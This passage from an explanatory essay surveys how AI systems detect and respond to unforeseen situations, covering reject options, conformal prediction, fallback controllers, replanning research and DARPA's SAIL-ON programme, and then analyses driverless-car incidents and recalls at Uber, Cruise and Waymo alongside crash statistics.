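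Again, nobody knows P(*x* | novel) in advance. In practice, developers can use an existing detector's score instead, or estimate the ratio from a sample of unsorted inputs that contains some novel ones. Confidence computed inside the model cannot guard against cases where the correct answer is not among the model's options. *SCOD* (2024) concludes that it is futile to look for an efficient algorithm that learns to solve this problem from familiar data alone, without assumptions about the distributions.

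*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for refusing to predict. An *ambiguity rejection* occurs when the model cannot reliably work out the answer in that region of the data, for example because two classes overlap. A *novelty rejection* occurs when the input is too unlike the training examples. To detect novelty, designers often put a separate filter in front of the predictor that compares each input with the training data. The filter doesn't use the predictor's output, so designers can add it to an existing system without retraining. But it also has no information about where the predictor makes mistakes, so it will pass ordinary-looking inputs that the predictor regularly gets wrong. A system that faces both problems therefore needs a check for ambiguity as well.

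Abstention also works only if the person who receives the case has time for it. When a new disease spreads, the number of X-rays that fit no label rises in the weeks when radiologists are busiest.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* outputs a set of labels instead of one and guarantees how often the set will include the true label. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when to abstain. The designer chooses an error rate ε, such as 5%, and a measure of how strange an example is. The program then tries each label on the new example and calculates a p-value, the share of all examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one with that label. A label stays in the set if its p-value is above ε.

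Suppose the program has 99 labelled specimens. If it labels the new one a stonefly, 30 of the 99 are at least as strange as the new one, so the p-value is 31/100 and "stonefly" stays in the set. If it labels the new one a caddisfly, only two are, so the p-value is 3/100 and "caddisfly" drops out. With only one label left, the program answers "stonefly". If both labels had stayed in, it would have abstained because of ambiguity. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a novelty rejection.

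In the strictest version, which adds each new labelled example to its records and breaks ties at random, the set misses the true label with probability exactly ε. This holds for any classifier and any measure of strangeness. Versions with a fixed set of comparison examples are more practical but have a weaker guarantee.

The 5% applies to all the sets together, and the error rate among the answers the program actually gives can be higher. With two labels, a set containing both is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so

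error rate of single answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single answers

If half the specimens get both labels and no set is empty, all the errors are in the other half, where the error rate is 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several formulas for this rate and that none was fully correct for its setting.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A twig after a long run of insects violates this assumption. Its true label isn't among the candidates, so every possible set is wrong, and the error rate for twigs is 100% whatever ε the designer chose. An empty set would at least stop the program from naming the twig, but whether the set is empty depends on the measure of strangeness. If that measure is one minus the softmax probability, a twig scored at 94% is rated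 no stranger than a stonefly scored at 94%. Unusual examples of known insects can also produce empty sets.

### Handing control to a simpler system

A machine that is already moving can't just abstain, so engineers often give it two controllers. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simple one stands by. The simple controller performs less well, but it has so few rules that engineers can prove it keeps the machine within safe limits. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the complex one's next move. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the simple controller before that move.

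Suppose a learned planner drives the delivery robot at 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is speed² / (2 × deceleration), or 2 metres. With a safety margin, the monitor switches to the simple controller when an obstacle is 2.5 metres away. The monitor doesn't need to identify the obstacle or detect whether the planner has misjudged it, so it works for many events that nobody foresaw.

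But the proof that the simple controller is safe also relies on a model. On a freshly mopped floor, the robot might brake only half as hard and need 4 metres to stop. If it starts braking 2.5 metres from the obstacle, it will still be moving at about 1.2 metres per second when it hits. The monitor also has to sense the obstacle, and it may not detect a glass door. Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the main unit and failed on the same number.

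Designers could instead have a novelty detector trigger the switch, but false alarms then become a problem. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images and checks ten images per second will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Designers can require several alarms in a row before switching, but the system will then respond later to real danger.

Some machines have no safe default. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, whereas a car can often stop, although stopping has its own dangers. Under Chow's rule, if doing nothing is as bad as taking the wrong action, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 0, so the system never abstains. It has to act on its best estimate, preferably in a way that leaves room for correction, such as flying higher or moving more slowly. Designers can also arrange a safe option in advance. Airliners, for example, normally carry enough fuel to reach a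 second airport if they can't land at the first.

### Noticing that a plan has failed

A more ambitious response is to change the plan and continue with the task. This requires *execution monitoring*, in which a program compares each step's intended result with its actual result. An early example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972 to move between rooms and push boxes. In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described PLANEX, the program that carried out Shakey's plans.

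For every point in a plan, PLANEX had a list of the conditions that must hold for the rest of the plan to work. Before each action it checked these lists, starting from the end of the plan, and continued from the latest point whose conditions were all true. Suppose the plan was to go to a door, go through it and push a box. If the robot was already in the second room, PLANEX skipped to pushing the box. If a wheel had slipped and the robot had not reached the door, PLANEX repeated the first step. If no list had all its conditions met, the robot needed a new plan.

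Replanning fixes a failure only if the model behind the new plan has improved. If the delivery robot's map still shows a clear corridor after the robot has bumped into the glass door, the planner may produce the same route again. PLANEX checked only the conditions that its plan required, so it would not detect anything else, however important.

*Goal-driven autonomy*, developed mainly from about 2010, addresses this by allowing the goal to change. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described an early system in 2010. It looks for a discrepancy between the expected and observed states, explains it, forms a new goal if the explanation calls for one, and decides which of its goals to pursue. For example, if the delivery robot detects smoke, it might infer that there is a fire and switch from delivering its parcel to raising the alarm. The weak point is the explanation. If the designers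 listed fire as a cause of smoke but did not think of a smoke machine at an office party, the robot will mistake the machine's smoke for a fire and raise the alarm.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly-playing program that adjusts its rules to explain discrepancies between what it predicts and what it observes. In one example, a player with 500 in cash pays the fine of 50 to leave jail. The program predicts a balance of 450 but observes 477. It then tries every fine from 1 to 500 and keeps those that would produce the observed balance, in this case only 23. The program updates its simulator with the new fine and searches for the best move under the new rules.

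An explanation can fit the observation and still be wrong. Suppose the fine is still 50, but the bank now gives 27 to anyone who leaves jail. The balance would again be 477. If the program could vary the fine but could not represent a gift, it would conclude that the fine was 23. This mistake would do no harm until a player left jail by rolling a double, which costs nothing, and received 27 that the program had not predicted. Thai and colleagues limit the effect of such mistakes by simulating only a few moves ahead and using a separate formula to estimate the value of the resulting position.

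### Reopening learning when a rule fails

The Monopoly program could only adjust rules that its designers had written. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a program that learns its own rules in small grid games. It is "neuro-symbolic" because a neural network chooses actions and a readable list of rules predicts their results. Each rule has a set of conditions, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent has the yellow key, is in front of the door and performs "unlock", the door becomes unlocked.

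WorldCloner builds its list of rules from experience. When it observes a result that no rule covers, it writes a new rule for that exact situation. It widens a rule's range of positions if the action and effect are right but the range is too narrow. If a rule predicts the wrong effect, WorldCloner splits the rule around the exception. Once the agent performs well, WorldCloner stops learning and only monitors its predictions. It resumes learning when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions keep failing in the same situation.

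After a change, WorldCloner can correct a rule from a single observation. The network takes much longer to learn new behaviour, so WorldCloner also trains it on imagined games that follow the corrected rules. Balloch and colleagues used 60% real and 40% imagined experience, because the agent did not fully recover with more imagined experience. They compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard learning method without a world model, and with DreamerV2, which has a neural world model. The table shows how many real steps each method needed after a change to reach 95% of its eventual performance, averaged over three runs.

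| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time, but DreamerV2 was faster when the key changed and about as fast when the lava became deadly. WorldCloner's main advantage in those two cases was that it used less computation, since DreamerV2 made more than 200 times as many network updates. Both methods' results varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little.

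DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the harmless lava because its model kept predicting that lava was deadly. The agent avoided the lava, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. The old route still reached the goal, so nothing appeared wrong. PPO and WorldCloner occasionally strayed from the old route, but still needed more than 25,000 steps to react. A system that revises its model only after a failed prediction can go indefinitely without noticing a change for the better.

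Requiring two failures prevents WorldCloner from reacting to a fluke, but it also means that when harmless lava becomes deadly, the agent has to die at least twice before it resumes learning. That is acceptable in a game, but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

### Relearning one step of a plan

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) keeps the old plan and learns a replacement only for the step that failed. The test environment is a Minecraft-like grid where an agent follows a plan to make a pogo stick. When a step does not have its expected effect, the agent starts learning by trial and error. It receives a large reward for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task, a penalty if it gets the missing item but has made the task impossible, and a small penalty for every other move. It also tries the failed step and any newly available actions more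 often than others, on the assumption that they are related to the problem.

In the hardest test, the agent could get rubber only from a new kind of tree, by standing one block away and placing a tap between itself and the tree. The planner's language had no term for standing one block away, but the agent learned a sequence of moves that put it there. The plan then failed a second time because it required breaking the new tree, which the agent could not do. The agent learned a way around that too.

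The table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with the faster of two methods that retrain an existing network for the whole task. Each cell gives the number of steps needed to adapt and the success rate afterwards.

| Change | RAPid-Learn | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new tree | 28,500 / 95% | Did not converge |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire, with axe and water supplied | 4,020 / 97% | 176,000 / 93% |
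| Trees need an axe, which the agent must fetch | 2,350 / 95% | 98,000 / 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must fetch water | 8,610 / 98% | 167,000 / 90% |
| Trees yield only planks, by scraping | 6,820 / 86% | 68,600 / 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted 10 to 44 times as fast as the other method where both succeeded, though this version had a lower final success rate on the scraping task. It is faster because most of the plan still works, so it has less to relearn.

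Adaptation was easier in this experiment than it would often be outside a game. The environment gave the agent each new action it needed, such as "place tap", so the agent only had to work out when to use it. Goel and colleagues also assume that the goal stays the same and that a plan exists. The agent could restart the task thousands of times, which would be slow and expensive for a physical robot. The new skill remains a neural network attached to the failed step, and Goel and colleagues had not yet found a way to convert it into a rule that the planner could use in other plans.

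### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

Results like these are hard to interpret when the same people build a system and choose the surprises it is tested on, because they may prepare it for the changes they have in mind. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to prevent this in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's methods and lessons. Ten teams designed agents, and six others invented the novelties and ran the tests. A "firewall" between the two groups kept the novelties secret from the designers. The tests used games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, as well as image and activity recognition.

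By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a separate military domain. Holder and colleagues use chess to illustrate the types.

| Type | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
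| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A chess program's rules already allow a new opening but don't provide for pieces that return from capture, so only the second is a gap in its model.

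In each trial, an agent and a conventional baseline program first faced ordinary games or images, and the evaluators introduced a novelty at a moment unknown to the agent. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent raised its first alarm after that moment. The evaluators also recorded the delay and the share of trials with a false alarm. Two ratios measured how well the agent coped:

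reaction performance = agent's score after the novelty / baseline's score before it

task improvement = agent's score after / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the novelty and 30% afterwards, while the agent wins 60% afterwards. The agent's reaction performance is 60/80 = 0.75, so it wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the novelty. Its task improvement is 60/(60 + 30), or about 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that it did no better than the baseline. Task improvement would also be 0.67 if the agent won 2% of its games and the baseline 1%, so it has to be read alongside reaction performance. The evaluators calculated both ratios over all the games after the novelty and over the first tenth of them. They also calculated task improvement over the last tenth, to separate the immediate effect from later learning.

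Reaction performance can also be high because an agent was already strong before the novelties. An outside team tested Thai and colleagues' Monopoly player on more than 60 novelties, and the designers and evaluators hid their work from each other. The player raised no false alarms and detected every novelty except in the hardest of nine categories, where it missed 20%. Some novelties in that category appeared only if the player acquired a particular set of properties, which it might never do. Its reaction performance was between 1.13 and 1.52, but its win rate before the novelties was already 1.22 to 1.50 times the baseline's. In five of the nine categories, this ratio fell after the rules changed.

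Thai and colleagues' own tests isolate the effect of handling novelty more clearly. With the novelty-handling component, their player won 82% to 90% of its games, depending on the type of change. Without it, the same player never updated its rules but still won 68% to 76%.

This fits SAIL-ON's finding that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents never adapted and still performed well because how they chose actions did not depend on the details that had changed, as with the CartPole program that balanced its pole under altered gravity. Holder and colleagues conclude that designers have to divide limited resources between detecting novelty and coping with it. Other systems still need detection before they can respond. A game-playing agent can keep playing while it learns, but an insect classifier can't pass a twig to an expert unless something has marked the twig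 as suspect.

SAIL-ON also found that an agent's ability to characterise a novelty did not significantly improve its adaptation. One possible reason is that the agents had to describe novelties using the eight types, which can be too general to guide action. A chess program can do very little with "the relations have changed" when choosing its next move. A Monopoly program could use a more specific description, such as "the fine is now 23", directly in its calculations. Holder and colleagues do not report a test that compares the two kinds of description.

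An agent that acts, such as a Monopoly player, has another advantage over a classifier because it can try something and observe the result. A classifier needs somebody to label unfamiliar images. When an insect classifier abstains on a specimen, an expert's identification can be used in the current count and also become training data for a new label.

The designers knew the eight types of novelty but not the particular changes, so the firewall did not make the novelties completely unforeseen. Secrecy also made it harder for peer reviewers to verify the results. The programme found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, so a reaction performance of 0.75 on one set of novelties is a poor predictor of how the same agent would do on the next.

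## Driverless cars in situations their designers did not foresee

Driverless taxis on public roads use most of the responses described so far, and when something goes wrong, investigators and regulators often publish what the software did. The cases include a death in 2018, a serious injury in 2023, and several incidents in 2025 and 2026 at Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market.

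### Three safeguards and their assumptions

SAE International, the engineering association that defines the industry's terms, calls the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself its *operational design domain* (ODD). These conditions can include certain types of road, areas, weather and times of day. A company might limit its cars to the surface streets of one city and keep them parked in heavy rain.

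A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, protects against dangers that the designers know about. In May 2026, Waymo reported a defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo had no permanent repair yet, so, according to a letter from NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. It could do this because it knew by then that water was the problem. Designers can't exclude events they haven't thought of, so these events often occur inside the ODD, where the car keeps driving.

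If a trip can't continue, the car should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which is a stable stop in its lane or at the side of the road. This fallback plays the same role as the simple controller in the Simplex architecture. It assumes that a stopped car is safer than a moving one, and that the car has a correct model of its surroundings until it stops.

In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere looks at the car's camera images and gives it information or advice, for example by confirming that a lane is open. The software still does the driving. This arrangement relies on somebody being free to answer and on the car requesting help when it needs it, but a car that misreads a scene with high confidence may not request it.

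### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road but was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction and shows how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her.

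| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
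| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old one. Without an earlier position to compare, it couldn't calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered about six metres between the first row and the last.

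When a label lasted long enough for the software to calculate her speed, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Like the coin program that considered only 0.4 and 0.6, the software was therefore choosing between two false hypotheses until the last moments, and under both she would stay out of the car's way.

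The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard needlessly. The software therefore sounded an alarm and began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was relying on the operator to handle emergencies, and it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

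Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found that sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injury to people testing automated cars. The one-second delay before braking mattered only because the software recognised the danger so late. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 44 miles per hour stops in about 28 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. Even with the delay, a correct prediction two and a half seconds before the impact would have left just enough room to stop.

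The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. Under the earlier distinction between error and fault, the car's false prediction was the error. The faults were a design that left out people crossing the road and Uber's reliance on a bored operator to make up for that omission.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

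On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over. After a brief stop, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had designed the software to pull the car over after such a collision to avoid blocking traffic. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software never classified them as part of a person or tracked them.

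The car stopped before it had finished pulling over because one of its wheels was slipping, which the software wrongly classified as a mechanical fault. Stopping was the right action, and without that error the car might have dragged her further.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car. Here it caused further injury, because the software chose it after misidentifying what had just happened. Remote assistance did not help, since the whole movement took only seconds.

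A human driver who had just seen a person fall in front of the car would have known that she must still be somewhere close. The tests with a ball that rolls behind a box measure the same ability in video models. For a car, the safest rule after losing track of a person in a collision is to treat the space underneath as occupied until somebody has looked. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. (A *recall* of a driverless car usually means a software update, and the company that operates the cars can install it remotely.)

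### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. Driverless cars stopped at these lights and in the middle of intersections, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Waymo suspended its service that evening and published an explanation three days later.

Waymo's designers had foreseen traffic lights without power. The company said its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for a person to confirm its decision first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer while traffic built up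 around them.

Driverless cars' requests for help can quickly exceed what the people answering them can handle. Suppose 30 people can each answer one request per minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive per minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 50 per minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait almost seven minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

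A company that staffs its remote-assistance office for a normal day assumes that its cars will need help independently of each other. That is roughly true for fallen trees and double-parked lorries, but a power cut affects thousands of intersections at once, and every car responds in the same way because they all run the same software. Ariane 5's backup computer failed alongside the active one for the same reason. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but they don't all depend on one office for help.

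Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross with fewer confirmations. This should shorten the backlog, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually dangerous. The trade is reasonable if the 7,000 crossings went well, since they would show directly that the cars can handle traffic lights that are out. The remedy won't help when some other event makes the whole fleet request confirmation at once, unless Waymo has anticipated that event.

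### Closed freeway lanes

In 2025, Waymo took its driverless taxis onto freeways, where road workers often close lanes and ramps. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

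CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger who was travelling home to San Francisco in May when the lanes began to merge. He recalled construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up.

Waymo says that in the May events the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would correct the first error but might not correct the second, since a car can identify a row of cones correctly and still drive through it if its software gives higher priority to avoiding another hazard. The flooded lanes are a similar case, because the cars detected the water and still didn't stop, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have been enough.

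Waymo took its cars off the freeways and updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority. It also made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in one, which is a good rule for uncertain situations because it gives the car more time with little downside. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company reported that it began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

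The cars soon entered closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises a later recall filing, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Waymo has had the same difficulty with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report showed a Waymo car passing in front of such a bus, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus but set off again before it had finished signalling. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the regulator opened a further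 inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

These repeats suggest that an update can correct the recorded incidents without correcting all similar ones. A road worker would recognize all lane closures as the same kind of situation, but a car's software may handle a sign on a ramp in Phoenix, a line of cones beside a merge and a closure unlike any it has encountered as separate cases. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly before and after each update. If its cars drove far more freeway miles in the autumn, the error rate could have fallen even though the incidents continued.

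### Police officers who overrule the road

A police officer can suspend the ordinary rules of the road. In default logic, the rule "a car may proceed when the way is clear" holds only until something contradicts it, such as an officer's raised hand. The car has to recognise the signal and stop applying the rule until the officer lets it go.

A collision on 8 May 2026 shows why a driverless car needs to remember a police officer's signal after it loses sight of the officer. AutoSpies describes the collision based on Waymo's filing. An officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

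The officer's instruction still applied, but the car acted as though it had ended once the officer was out of sight. In Tempe, Uber's software lost Herzberg's earlier positions, and the Cruise car lost track of a person it had just hit. All three cars needed information from a few seconds earlier that their current sensor readings did not supply.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a report that Waymo filed with the regulator, appears to describe the same collision, which took place in Austin, Texas, in May, at 8 miles per hour and without reported injuries. Waymo wrote that officers were directing traffic and that one of them had waved the other car through, but it didn't mention any signal to the Waymo car or any loss of view. Waymo also reported that its car was within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to drive in. The road,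 the city and the cloudy weather were all among those conditions, so the car had no reason to hand over control.

The best-known incident took place on 6 November 2026 on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from the road. Officers were holding vehicles back with a *traffic break*, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the practice when he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

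A video filmed from the front row of traffic shows the Waymo car trying to get through, edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and then hesitating (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). An officer swerved into the gap, several others helped block the way, and the car stayed behind with the rest of the traffic. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, so the people who knew why the road was closed were not in touch with the remote assistants who could advise the car.

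The public accounts describe how the car moved but not why. It may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, in which case it needs better perception. Or it may have recognised them and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, in which case it needs a rule like Hogan's, that drivers stay behind a police car with its lights on even when they don't know what it is doing. A general rule like this is valuable because it covers police tactics that the designers have never seen.

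Staying behind the police isn't always enough. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if an officer directs it onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive. A prankster could easily stop a car that obeyed every raised hand. Language models have the same problem with surprising documents, since the right response depends on who is giving the instruction and what authority they have.

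### California's freeway restriction and the November recalls

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that a DMV spokesman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the deficiencies. Waymo replied that the recent incidents on Route 101 had involved no collisions or injuries.

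Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets.

In effect, the regulator had made the ODD smaller. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) traces this power to rules the DMV adopted in April, which let the agency restrict part of a company's operations for public safety. Such an order can work without anyone knowing why the cars fail, as long as the danger stays within an area that people can mark on a map. A company can easily follow an order to avoid freeways, but not one to avoid intersections with police officers, because nobody knows in advance where the officers will be.

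On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had not finished a remedy for the recall over closed freeway lanes, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other recall concerned intersections where people direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed that update on 6 November. The traffic break on I-280 happened the same day, but the incident is not evidence that the update failed, because the recall covers hand signals at intersections.

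### Where each model was incomplete

The cases fall into four types: the software did not recognise an object, it misread an event, a person overrode the ordinary rule, or the fallback caused harm. Some cases fit more than one type.

| Case | Type | What the car lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Object unrecognised | A prediction that people may cross anywhere |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Event misread, then a harmful fallback | The fact that a person was under the car |
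| Waymo, power cut | Harmful fallback | Somebody free to answer |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Object unrecognised | The meaning of the closure signs |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones | Object unrecognised, or wrong priority | Recognition of the closed lane, or a high enough rank for it |
| Waymo, officer in Austin | Rule overridden by a person | A memory that the signal still applied |
| Waymo, traffic break on I-280 | Rule overridden by a person | Apparently, the meaning of police cars across the road |

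"Object unrecognised" is a slightly misleading description of the Tempe case. The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and a correct label might not have saved her, because the software had no prediction for a pedestrian crossing there. Wrong priority is not one of the four types, and the flooded lanes don't fit any of them well either. There, the cars recognised the hazard but responded too weakly, no person had intervened, and no fallback caused the damage.

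All of these events lay within what Dietterich calls the known universe. Car designers already knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, that power fails and that police officers direct traffic. But they had left something out, or had included it without foreseeing a particular combination, such as an officer briefly hidden by passing traffic. This is partly good news, because engineers can find such gaps by thinking through ordinary situations and varying them. Smoke, for example, is a familiar hazard, yet Engadget reports that the robotaxi company Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify it.

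### What crash rates show

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. A report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found about 65% fewer crashes in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo claims larger reductions, with 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Institute's figure deserves more weight because it is independent, but it counts all crashes, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's.

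Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The average safety record of driverless cars already includes the many unforeseen events the cars met, and it would be worse if those events had caused many crashes. The average is therefore the right number for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver for a typical trip. A driverless service can have the failures described in this section and still prevent many injuries overall.

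But an average can hide very poor performance in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles everywhere. A driverless car has 0.2 on ordinary roads, which make up 99.9% of its miles, and 10 in the unusual situations that make up the rest. Its overall rate is

0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.21 crashes per million miles

The car has 79% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but in unusual situations it is ten times as dangerous as they are. If it were as safe in those situations as it is elsewhere, the overall reduction would rise only to 80%.

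Crash statistics also omit failures that don't end in a crash. Driverless cars blocked streets during the power cut, and the traffic break ended safely because officers used their cars as barriers. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, of which AutoSpies counted 11. That is reassuring but isn't strong evidence that such incursions are safe, because even if each one had a 24% chance of a collision, a run of 11 without any would happen about one time in 20.

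Very rare failures may not appear in the statistics until they hurt someone. In its 2023 recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions occur independently, a fleet that drives five million miles has a 61% to 95% chance of having none, in which case its record would not reveal the flaw in the software.

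The calculation also depends on future driving resembling the miles already driven. A record from surface streets is weak evidence of how the cars will perform on freeways, and each software update changes how they drive. Events that affect the whole fleet are even harder to judge from an average, because a thousand cars going through the same power cut provide only one test of how the service copes with a power cut.

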